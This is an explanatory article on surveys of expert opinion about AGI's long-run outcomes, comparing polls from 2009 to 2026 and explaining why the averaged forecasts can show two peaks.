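# Expert opinion on the outcomes of artificial general intelligence, and why the forecasts can have two peaks

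## The question put to experts and what a bimodal answer means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can do. Opinions about what it would mean for humanity range from an age of abundance to extinction, and nobody has an established method for working out which is more likely. So since 2009, researchers have asked people who know the field for their own probabilities, using paper forms at conferences, emailed surveys of thousands of published authors, and forecasting tournaments.

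The public usually sees these forecasts as a single average chance of catastrophe, which hides how the full answers are distributed. In an early poll of 35 people at an Oxford conference, *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reported bimodal answers, meaning answers with two peaks. Respondents put more weight on extremely good and extremely bad consequences than on those in between, and this was because many individuals expected both extremes, not because the group had split into two camps. Whether experts in general think this way depends on exactly what question they were asked and which of several distributions has the two peaks.

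### The outcome question

The most widely used wording comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, who put the same question to researchers in 2019, reprint it in full. Respondents first assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist at some point. They then say how probable they find five kinds of overall long-run impact on humanity, with probabilities adding to 100%:

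- extremely good, with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example
- on balance good
- more or less neutral
- on balance bad
- extremely bad, with human extinction as the example

A person's profile is the set of five probabilities they give. Someone with a profile of 20/40/20/15/5 thinks a moderately good outcome is the most likely and gives extinction or something like it a 5% chance.

The 2011 form had the same five boxes, with small differences. Sandberg and Bostrom labelled the last one "Extremely bad/existential catastrophe", gave no example for the best one, and asked about the "ultimate consequences" of machine intelligence at and beyond the human level. "Existential catastrophe" is usually broader than extinction, since it also covers disasters that people survive but never recover from.

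In the ESPAI version, the best category can be read more broadly than the worst. A long boom in medicine and living standards could reasonably count as rapid growth in human flourishing, whereas very few outcomes are comparable to human extinction. Putting 20% on each end therefore doesn't imply that the possible gain is as large as the possible loss. The categories are ordered, but the distances between them aren't measured, so a peak at one end partly reflects how wide a range of outcomes a respondent thinks that category covers.

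### What the answers assume

Because respondents take HLMI for granted, their answers are conditional probabilities. Write H for "HLMI exists at some point" and E for "its long-run impact is extremely bad". The outcome question yields P(E | H), the probability of E given H. The chance that HLMI arrives and turns out extremely badly is a smaller number:

P(H and E) = P(H) × P(E | H)

A respondent who gives a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if HLMI arrives, and thinks there is a 60% chance that it ever will, puts the chance of both at 6%. Someone who thinks HLMI is impossible can still answer the question as a hypothetical. Two of the 35 people in the 2011 poll gave dates that implied it would never arrive. The answers also don't show when respondents expect HLMI, so someone who expects it in five years and someone who expects it in two centuries can give the same probabilities.

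The 2023 ESPAI also included questions that named extinction directly. One was about the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and lasting disempowerment. Respondents did not have to assume HLMI, so those who doubted it would ever exist had a reason to give a lower probability. But the question also covers harm from weaker systems, which could raise the answer. This probability and the one that assumes HLMI are often quoted as if they were the same figure, but they can differ.

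### HLMI and AGI

Under the ESPAI definition in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), HLMI exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are instructed to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people have adopted. HLMI could therefore exist while most people still have their jobs.

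That standard is demanding because "every task" includes plumbing and surgery, and because a machine that did everything well but cost more than a worker would not meet it. The 2011 definition was less strict. It required a machine that can substitute for humans in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills, but it had no condition on cost and did not mention physical work. Sandberg and Bostrom called this human-level machine intelligence and used "AGI" as a synonym.

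Other polls define AGI more loosely still. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, the poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of those researchers, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed. That would be hard to claim under a definition that requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than any worker.

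The definition therefore matters when two polls seem to disagree. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the 2019 survey changed the definition of HLMI and many other questions. The outcome question kept its wording in 2019, but respondents saw a different definition beside it. A person might well worry less about a machine that matches humans at office work than about one that outperforms them at everything, so a change in definition could look like a change in opinion.

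### Three distributions that can have two peaks

"Expert opinion is bimodal" can mean at least three things.

"Bimodal" can describe the average probability people gave to each category, which is what most bar charts show. It can also describe one person's answer, with high probability at both ends and little in the middle, which is called within-person bimodality. Or it can describe how a single probability, such as that of an extremely bad outcome, varies from person to person, with one cluster of low answers and another of high ones. This is called between-person bimodality, where one group expects good results and the other expects bad ones.

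An invented illustration shows how easily these come apart. Two groups of ten people answer the outcome question, in percent:

| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, all ten people | 40 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| Group B, five optimists | 75 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Group B, five pessimists | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 75 |
| Average profile of A | 40 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
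| Average profile of B | 40 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 40 |

The two groups' averages are identical. (The 10% in the middle is strictly a small peak of its own, but the high points are at the ends.) The members of Group A are uncertain, and they agree completely that things could go either way. Group B is divided: each member is fairly sure how things will go, but they disagree with one another, so the group's average profile doesn't match any member's view.

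The answers for "extremely bad" alone are enough to tell the groups apart. In A all ten people answer 40%, while in B five answer 5% and five answer 75%. The mean is 40% in both groups, so again it doesn't distinguish them, but the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, is 0 points in A and 35 in B. Comparing each person's answers for the two extremes shows the difference even better. In B everyone who gives a high answer for one extreme gives a low answer for the other, while in A everyone gives high answers for both.

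Some of the published statistics can't show whether respondents are split. Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents in 2023 gave a non-zero probability to both extremes, and that 48% of net optimists (people who found good outcomes more likely than bad ones) gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes. AI Impacts concludes from figures like these that there are few confident optimists or pessimists, and that high hopes and dire concerns usually go together. But both figures would be 100% for group B, which is as split as a group could reasonably be. All ten members give some probability to each extreme, and all five optimists give exactly 5% to the worst outcome.

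A person can also give non-zero answers at both ends without having a bimodal profile. Someone who answers 10/50/25/10/5 has a single peak, at "on balance good", and would still be among the 64%. So these figures are good evidence that few researchers rule out either extreme, but within-person bimodality requires the same person to rate both extremes above the middle.

Averages can also hide two-peaked individuals. Suppose half of a group answers 40/5/10/5/40 and the other half 0/20/60/20/0. The average is 20/12.5/35/12.5/20, which is highest in the middle even though half the group has two peaks. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports average probabilities for four groups of experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013. In the group labelled TOP100, the average was 20% for extremely good and 40% for on balance good. Nearly everybody in that group may have given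 about 20% to the best outcome, but the average would be the same if one person in five had been certain of it and the rest had given it 0%.

### Mean and median

Surveys summarize answers with a mean or a median. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people who answered. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted, with half the answers at or below it and half at or above it.

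The mean and median are often far apart on questions about catastrophe, because answers can't go below zero but can go far above the median. If nine people answer 5% and one answers 95%, the median is still 5%, but the one high answer raises the mean to 14%.

For the 2023 question about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 answers. The lower half of respondents answered 5% or less, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27.4% to bring the overall mean to 16.2%. The median alone would therefore hide a large group of researchers who were much more worried.

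The December 2024 wave shows a similar gap between mean and median on the same subject. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter at or above 25%. This very wide spread does not establish that there are two peaks, because one cluster of low answers with a long tail to the right would produce the same gap and quartiles. Distinguishing a tail from a second cluster requires the individual answers and a formal test.

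The median also has a weakness, which group B illustrates. With five optimists and five pessimists, the median for "extremely bad" is 40%, halfway between the two middle answers of 5% and 75%. If one pessimist becomes an optimist, the median drops to 5%, while the mean only falls from 40% to 33%. Four people in ten still think catastrophe is the most likely result, but the median no longer reflects their answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes in the 2016 ESPAI. Readers could not tell from that figure alone whether such a minority existed.

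Medians also do not combine into a profile, because they may not add to 100%. In the 2019 survey, the five medians were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, which add to 75%. The five means always add to 100%, because each person's five probabilities do. The average profile therefore has to use means, which makes it sensitive to a few extreme answers.

### What different studies can reveal

Seeing all three distributions requires each respondent's complete profile. The 2011 conference poll collected complete profiles, but it had only 35 forms, so a handful of people can make or remove a peak. Its published account describes the pattern among individuals in one sentence and does not list the forms, so readers have to trust the two people who read them.

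The large surveys of published researchers are better suited to showing where two peaks come from. In the 2023 survey, 2,704 people answered the outcome question. Grace and colleagues plotted a random 800 of their forecasts, with one vertical bar per person, and put the anonymised data online. Anyone can use the data to count the people whose forecasts have two peaks, check whether the group splits into camps, and compute the average forecast.

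In experiments on wording, randomly chosen subsets of respondents receive different versions of a question. Most of these experiments measure how much the wording alone changes the mean, median and spread of estimates of a single probability. They offer indirect evidence about bimodality, because if a small change of format can shift many answers, it may also be able to create or flatten a peak.

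Forecasting tournaments and expert panels also usually cover single events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments, gave 70%. Individual answers to such a question can show whether forecasters form two clusters, but not within-person bimodality, because nobody also gave a probability for a very good outcome. The event is also far milder than anything in the "extremely bad" category, so a forecaster could give it 90% and still expect HLMI to go well.

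Polls in which each person chooses one answer are the least informative about individuals. In the Cybernews poll, which is of this type, Playtech reports that 48.5% of the researchers expected a very good or fairly good long-term effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. These are shares of people, not probabilities. If ten people each thought the best and worst outcomes equally likely, each would have to choose one of the two or a middle answer. If some chose the best and the others the worst, the chart would show two opposing groups even though all ten held the same view.

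## Polls of conference attendees and volunteers

The first of these polls took place at conferences about AGI. They used convenience samples, surveying people who were easy to reach rather than drawing respondents from a list of experts. Attendees have usually thought about the outcomes of AGI for longer than most AI researchers have, and their decision to attend probably goes along with particular views about what AGI would do.

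### AGI-09

AGI-09 was a conference in Washington, DC, in March 2009 for researchers who wanted to build general intelligence. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 participants. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students. Most of the others did research at companies or independent organisations, and one was a software patent attorney. All but four were actively doing AI research. The survey wasn't anonymous, and its response rate is unknown.

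The question about outcomes was quite different from the later five-box version. Participants considered three scenarios, in which an open-source project, the US military or a company seeking profit built the first AGI able to pass the Turing test. Passing meant conversing well enough to pass for a human. For each scenario, participants gave the probability of an outcome that was "strongly negative-to-humanity", in the wording given by AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

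The answers varied widely. Four of the 21 respondents put the chance of a harmful outcome above 60% for every builder. Only four people gave the same estimate for all three builders. The other 17 thought the danger depended at least partly on who built AGI first, but they disagreed about which builder was the most dangerous. Several worried mainly about the AGI itself, while others worried more about the people who would control it.

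Nobody gave a probability for a very good outcome, so the survey shows only how people differed from one another. The comments suggest that many respondents also had great benefits in mind. One expert thought AGI could bring great wealth, great health and a long, early retirement for everyone. Goertzel and colleagues considered hope for something like this a core motive for much AGI research. Another expert expected machines to do virtually all trained intellectual work for pennies an hour, which would eliminate most decently paid jobs.

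*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the academic write-up, emphasises disagreement about dates and the order of milestones. The median participant saw a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040. AI Impacts thinks attendees of an AGI conference are probably highly selected for optimism about timing. It's less obvious how this affects their estimates of risk, since somebody who expects AGI soon can be excited about it, frightened of it, or both.

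Disagreement about the danger also long predates AGI-09. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. He asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* quotes his brief account of the answers. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

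### The Oxford poll of January 2011

Sandberg and Bostrom ran the poll with the two-peaked result on 16 January 2011, at the Future of Humanity Institute's Winter Intelligence conference. The institute was a research centre at Oxford University. They collected 35 anonymous paper forms and put the response rate at about 41%, which implies that about 85 people could have answered.

Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest came from business and from other fields, including neuroscience and literature. Most had thought about machine intelligence before they arrived. Their prior interest averaged 3.75 on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "major research focus", where 4 meant a minor research focus or sustained study.

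The results of the outcome question appear only as a chart, so there are no exact percentages to compare with those of later polls. The pollsters state that many individuals gave strong weight to both extremes. They also report "great disagreement and uncertainty" about whether the consequences would be catastrophic, and compare their results with the lack of consensus at AGI-09.

Those statements are compatible. One person might answer 60/5/5/5/25 and another 25/5/5/5/60. Both answers have two peaks, but the two people disagree strongly about which peak is higher. So the Oxford group may well have been divided about the odds even if it had no separate camps of optimists and pessimists.

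One participant pointed out that extremely good and extremely bad consequences might coexist, with great benefits that bring an extraordinary need for control. If some people thought this way, high probabilities at both ends of their forms described a single mixed future rather than two alternative futures. The form allowed this reading because it asked for the probability of each of five types of consequence without instructing people to make them add up to 100%.

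Respondents who gave a later year for a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence also tended to give a higher probability to neutral consequences, with a correlation of 0.8 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The form had 17 variables, which make more than a hundred possible pairs, so several correlations would look significant by chance. After Sandberg and Bostrom corrected for this, only three remained significant, including this one. Another, at 0.64, was between expecting an open-source project to reach human-level machine intelligence first and expecting an extremely good outcome.

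A correlation of 0.8 from 35 forms calls for some caution. About half of the 10% dates fell between 2020 and 2030 and the latest was 2080, so a few people with late dates could account for much of it. If the relationship is real, it matters for every poll of this kind. Conferences about AGI attract people who expect it fairly soon, and they would be the least inclined to choose "neutral", so part of the dip in the middle could come from who attends.

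Academic background made no significant difference to the answers about outcomes. This is weak evidence that the fields agree, because with six philosophers and eight AI researchers, the poll could have detected only a very large difference.

Sandberg and Bostrom called the exercise an informal poll of an already self-selected group and advised readers to take it with "a large grain of salt". They cited the small number of forms, the simple questionnaire, and the presence of visiting groups whose members presumably had correlated views. Because of that correlation, the effective sample size was probably below 35.

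### Four groups with the same question

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller put a nearly identical outcome question to four groups. This time it was an online form, reached through a personal link for everyone except the Greek group, and it displayed the running total in red until the five probabilities added up to 100%. HLMI meant a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a lower bar than the ESPAI definition. The groups were:

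- PT-AI, the participants of a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, mostly theorists and often critical of claims that progress would be easy
- AGI, the participants of two linked conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on building AGI and one on its impacts and risks
- EETN, the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published AI researchers
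- TOP100, the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports these response rates and mean probabilities:

| Group | People asked | People who answered | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
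| AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 (29%) | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

Only the AGI conference attendees have two clear peaks. Their average falls from 28% for the best outcome to 12% in the middle, then rises to 24% for the worst. The most-cited researchers (the TOP100 group) have a single peak of 40% at "on balance good". The AGI group put 52% on the two extremes, and the TOP100 group put 28%. This is the most informative comparison in any of the conference polls, because both groups answered the same question on the same form within about half a year. It suggests that the two-peaked average of 2011 reflected a particular kind of audience rather than AI experts in general.

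The other two groups don't have a convincing second peak either. The Greek average slopes down from 31% to 6%. The PT-AI average is nearly flat, with 17% to 24% in every box, and the rise from 17% to 18% at the bad end is too small to be meaningful.

The AGI attendees differed from the most-cited researchers mainly in the probability they gave the worst outcome, which was 24% against the researchers' 8%. For the best outcome, the figures were 28% and 20%. The Greek researchers were the most hopeful group about an extremely good outcome but among the least worried about catastrophe, so high hopes alone don't produce the two-peaked pattern. On average, all four groups thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, as did 68% of the published researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023.

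Only 29 people in the TOP100 group responded, but one or two unusual answers couldn't have created this gap. A single respondent can move the group's average by at most 3.4 points, so at least five of the 29 would have had to switch from 0% to 100% to raise its figure for catastrophe from 8% to 24%. The 71 people who never responded are a bigger source of uncertainty.

The study's headline finding was that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad result. This is the pooled figure, 31%, and 72 of the 170 responses behind it came from the AGI conference. The figure was 36% for the AGI group, 35% for PT-AI, 21% for the TOP100 group and 19% for the Greek group. "One in three" is therefore a fair summary for the conference attendees, but about one in five is more accurate for the two groups selected by publications or citations.

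(Anyone who looks up the results online will find a different pooled set. The page that PT-AI hosts gives 26, 30, 20, 15 and 19%, which add up to 110%. Scaled down to 100% they come within about a point of the published averages, so the two sets don't conflict in substance.)

These figures are averages, so they could reflect either uncertainty in each AGI attendee's own forecast or disagreement between attendees. Müller and Bostrom put the anonymised raw data online, so readers can check which.

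### Why the groups might differ

Müller and Bostrom describe the contrast as one between "theoretical" groups (PT-AI and AGI) and "technical" ones (EETN and TOP100). The "theoretical" label doesn't fit the AGI group very well, since they also say that the vast majority of its participants do technical work. The PT-AI group did consist mostly of theorists, but it had no clear second peak.

The presence of risk specialists does not seem to explain the AGI group's result either. Only seven of the 111 people at the Oxford conferences came solely for the one on impacts and risks. Even if all seven answered and were certain of catastrophe, they would account for less than 10 of the group's 24 points.

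The groups differed more clearly on what they thought would happen after HLMI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* includes a question on how likely it is that machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. The median answer was 90% in the AGI group, 60% in PT-AI, 55% in EETN and 50% in TOP100. The AGI group also put the most weight on the two extreme outcomes, and TOP100 put the least. The groups were closer on when HLMI would arrive. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 in the AGI group and 2050 in TOP100.

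That makes sense if people think a machine at the level of a typical worker would change the economy, whereas one far beyond every human could change almost everything. But the evidence is weak, because there are only four groups and they differ in many other ways. The most-cited researchers (the TOP100 group) were older and more senior, and many worked in the United States. They also disagreed with the AGI attendees about which research approaches were promising, as 46% of the AGI group named whole brain emulation (copying a brain's workings in software) as an approach that could contribute most to HLMI, and nobody in the TOP100 group did.

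The invitation may also have affected who replied. The PT-AI and AGI respondents had been to conferences that the pollsters had organised or hosted, so they knew who was asking. Most people in the other two groups had probably never heard of either pollster. The pollsters' letter to the TOP100 group said that Bostrom would use the results in a forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and a researcher who found the subject silly might have deleted the email at that point.

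At least one invited expert refused on those grounds. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for criticizing AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, replied that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time, and that talk of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all work in AI.

To find out whether other non-respondents thought the same, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. Their dates for HLMI didn't suggest that non-respondents expected it later, although three people are too few to show much. More importantly, the published comparison covers only dates, so it offers no evidence about how non-respondents would have answered the outcome question.

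Some respondents also had doubts about the sample. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, Sam Freed said he wouldn't be in the field of human-like AI if he weren't strongly optimistic about the foreseeable future. J. Mark Bishop suspected an over-optimistic bias unless the sample came from a broad range of engineers and technologists working in AI. But people at AGI conferences gave the highest probability of catastrophe, although these comments would lead one to expect the most optimistic forecasts from them. Optimism about the results of AGI is therefore not the only thing that draws people to the field.

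Other comments suggest that respondents may have understood the question differently. Tom Ziemke found it odd to make people who don't believe in HLMI assume that it will exist, and thought their answers would be very hard to interpret. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, objected to asking about a single "impact on humanity" when people differ on what is good and bad, and asked what the impact should be compared with. David Davenport thought that superior machines would probably replace humanity, and that this was "probably a good thing", an evolutionary step like the one from Neanderthals to modern humans. He could reasonably have put that future in one of the best categories, while most people would put it in the worst, and an average would not show that they had rated the same outcome differently.

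### A summit of people who work on existential risk

Some polls of this kind now include people who work on AI risk for a living. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety, surveyed attendees before the event. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication, but did not report a response rate.

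Respondents answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half were between 14% and 50%.

These numbers are much higher than those for "extremely bad" in the 2012–13 groups, but the questions differ. The summit question has a deadline, doesn't assume AGI and includes causes other than AI. It also counts disempowerment, which some respondents didn't regard as necessarily bad. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this may not make the future bad. That person could give a high probability on the summit question and a low one for "extremely bad" on the outcome question.

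As at AGI-09, nobody gave a probability for a very good future, so the answers can't show whether any one person's forecast had two peaks. There is some sign of clustering between people. The most common range was 20 to 29%, and the organisers noticed a second cluster at 50% and above, with nine people at 70% or higher. But there were only 59 answers, and people tend to favour round numbers like 50%, so the second cluster could easily be an uneven tail rather than a separate peak.

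People who expected AGI later tended to give lower estimates of risk. The correlation was only −0.25, but its direction is broadly consistent with the 2011 poll, where later dates went with more neutral outcomes. The summit group as a whole expected AGI soon. Their median date for a 50% chance of machines that could automate more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025 was 2033.

The organisers acknowledged that most people who work on existential risk have already concluded that it deserves attention. Critics argued that the guest list favoured one cluster of opinion within AI safety, and that attendees had read influential memos from that cluster before they answered. The organisers replied that many had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos. Even if that is correct, it doesn't answer the objection about the guest list. The 25% is best read as the view of one professional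 community about the problem it exists to work on, not as an estimate of what AI researchers think.

### Volunteer forecasters for 2025

In another survey, the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, invited people on X and through its newsletter to predict how AI would develop up to the end of 2025, and 421 took part. The research organisation Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the AI Digest and another group, describes the participants as fairly junior. Of the 421, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. About 15% of all participants therefore had more than five years of experience.

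The volunteers expected AGI early and were worried about it. Half thought that HLMI, under the demanding ESPAI definition, would exist by 2030, and 90% thought it would exist by 2040. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction, though this figure doesn't show how likely they thought good outcomes were. Among the published researchers in the 2016 ESPAI, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, so the typical volunteer thought such an outcome at least twice as likely as the typical researcher had about nine years earlier. Some of the difference could come from opinions changing over an eventful decade, but people who follow an AI newsletter and volunteer to forecast AI progress are not a representative sample of the field.

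Unlike the conference polls, this one included forecasts whose outcomes are now known. The median forecast was close on some measures of AI capability. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On a set of professional cybersecurity tasks, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The volunteers were further off on AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

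This record is little help in deciding whose view of catastrophe to trust. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The forecasts also covered about a year, and a person could predict every benchmark score in that period correctly and still be badly wrong about what machines that outperform everyone would do to humanity.

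## Surveys of published AI researchers

Conference polls mostly reach people who are already interested in AGI. To reduce this bias, from 2016 AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at leading AI venues, whatever their views on AGI. The 2022 round covered authors at two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal, which nearly quadrupled the number of participants. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019. Most people invited to these surveys do not reply, so the results still depend partly on who does.

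Most of these researchers expect HLMI to go well, but few rule out disaster. On average, they assign a much lower probability to an extremely bad outcome than the AGI conference attendees did in 2012.

### Results from 2016 to 2023

The ESPAI rounds are easier to compare with one another than most polls. Almost all the questions in 2023 were identical to those in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The outcome question also has the largest sample of any question about catastrophe. Everyone who completed the survey received it, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, while many other questions went only to random subsets of respondents.

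| Survey | Fielded | Participants | Extremely good, median | Extremely bad, median | Extremely bad, mean | Share giving extremely bad at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 20% | 5% | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2% | – | – |
| ESPAI 2022 | June to August 2022 | 738 | 10% | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 10% | 5% | 9% | 38% |
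| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | – | – | – | – |

(Dashes mark missing figures. Press reports on the 2024 round quote a different question.)

The clearest long-term change is that the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both years. The 2019 survey's median for the best outcome was still 20%, so if that survey is comparable, the fall came after 2019. Its low median for the worst outcome, 2%, is harder to interpret because the definition of HLMI was different that year.

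Although medians don't form a profile, the five from 2019 have only one peak, at "on balance good", and fall steadily from there to the bad end.

Means allow a better comparison with the groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed in 2012 and 2013. The 2023 mean of 9% for "extremely bad" is close to the most-cited researchers' 8%. Only 29 people in that group replied, so a similar result from 2,704 people is useful. Even the 2022 mean of 14% is well below the AGI conference attendees' 24%.

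This makes it unlikely that the average profile in 2023 had the shape that Sandberg and Bostrom reported in 2011. Grace and colleagues show the means for the other categories in a chart, without printing the numbers. For the average to rise again at the bad end, "on balance bad" would have to average less than 9%. The remaining three categories would then share more than 82%, an average of over 27% each. That isn't impossible, but in 2012 and 2013 no group's average for "neutral" was above 23%. Even if the average did rise again, the second peak would be only 9% high.

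The 2022 survey leaves more room for a second peak. The worst outcome averaged 14%, so a second peak there would require "on balance bad" to average less than 14%. The other three outcomes would then total about 72% or more, and several of the earlier groups had average totals not far from that.

### How individuals answered in 2023

Even with this average, many people could have two-peaked forecasts, or a small camp could be convinced of disaster. The 2023 results are more informative about the camp than about the two-peaked forecasts.

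Of every 100 people who answered, 42 gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, 20 gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38 gave it 10% or more. The mean answer was 9%, which limits how many people can have given a high probability. If everyone had given the lowest answer in their range (0%, 5% or 10%), the mean would have been 4.8%, which is 4.2 points lower. Raising one answer in a hundred from 10% to 50% adds 0.4 points to the mean, so only ten or eleven people in a hundred could have answered 50% or more. Allowing for rounding, the limit is about 12% of respondents.

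If there is a camp of researchers who expect catastrophe, it is a small minority. The 38% who gave at least 10% can't have averaged much more than 21%, or the overall mean would be higher than 9%, so most of them must have answered well below 50%.

More than half of the respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance still thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones overall. Of the 68% of respondents who were net optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, which is about 33 of every 100 respondents. In total, 58 of every 100 gave at least 5%. The other 25 came from the 32% who weren't net optimists, so roughly four in five of that group gave at least 5%.

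Of the people who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. A smaller share of optimists, 48%, gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

These overlaps are strong evidence that researchers don't divide into people who see only benefits and people who see only danger. They are weaker evidence for two-peaked forecasts, because a forecast with one peak can still include both extremes. While 64% of respondents gave both extremes some probability, the other 36% gave at least one extreme zero probability, so their forecasts can't have had the pattern that Sandberg and Bostrom described.

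Age and experience don't appear to explain much of the disagreement, since Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome. The individual forecasts they chart range from extremely optimistic to extremely pessimistic. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) charts every respondent's forecast from 2022, ordered by the probability they gave to the worst outcome, and includes a similar chart for 2016. Together, the charts show individual forecasts from three rounds.

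### Why the 2023 answers were less extreme than those of 2022

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%. Grace and colleagues report that the average probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes both fell slightly.

The mean at the bad end probably fell mostly because fewer respondents gave very high answers. If a tenth of respondents had moved from 10% to 5%, the mean would have fallen by only half a point, but it fell by five. At most about 12% of respondents could have given even odds or worse in 2023, and the same calculation gives a maximum of about 24% for 2022. The actual shares may have been much lower in both years, but the upper tail could have shrunk a lot.

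Chance is unlikely to explain the difference of 10 percentage points between the two shares. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the standard error of that difference is about 2.3 points. The added venues don't seem to explain it either, since Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML.

Only 76% of participants answered the outcome question in 2022, compared with 97% in 2023. If those who skipped it in 2022 were less worried than the rest, the 2022 figures would be too high. But this could hardly explain the whole difference. For the two years to match, only about 12 of the 179 people who skipped the question (7%) could have given an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%, compared with 48% of those who answered.

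So from 2022 to 2023, researchers may well have come to expect less extreme outcomes. This is surprising because the 2023 survey followed the launch of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI. Respondents also expected HLMI sooner, with a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in 2022. The 2011 poll had found the opposite pattern, in which people who expected human-level machine intelligence later gave more probability to neutral consequences. The 2023 result doesn't refute that correlation, which compared individuals at one conference, but it does show that a whole field can expect HLMI sooner without expecting more extreme results.

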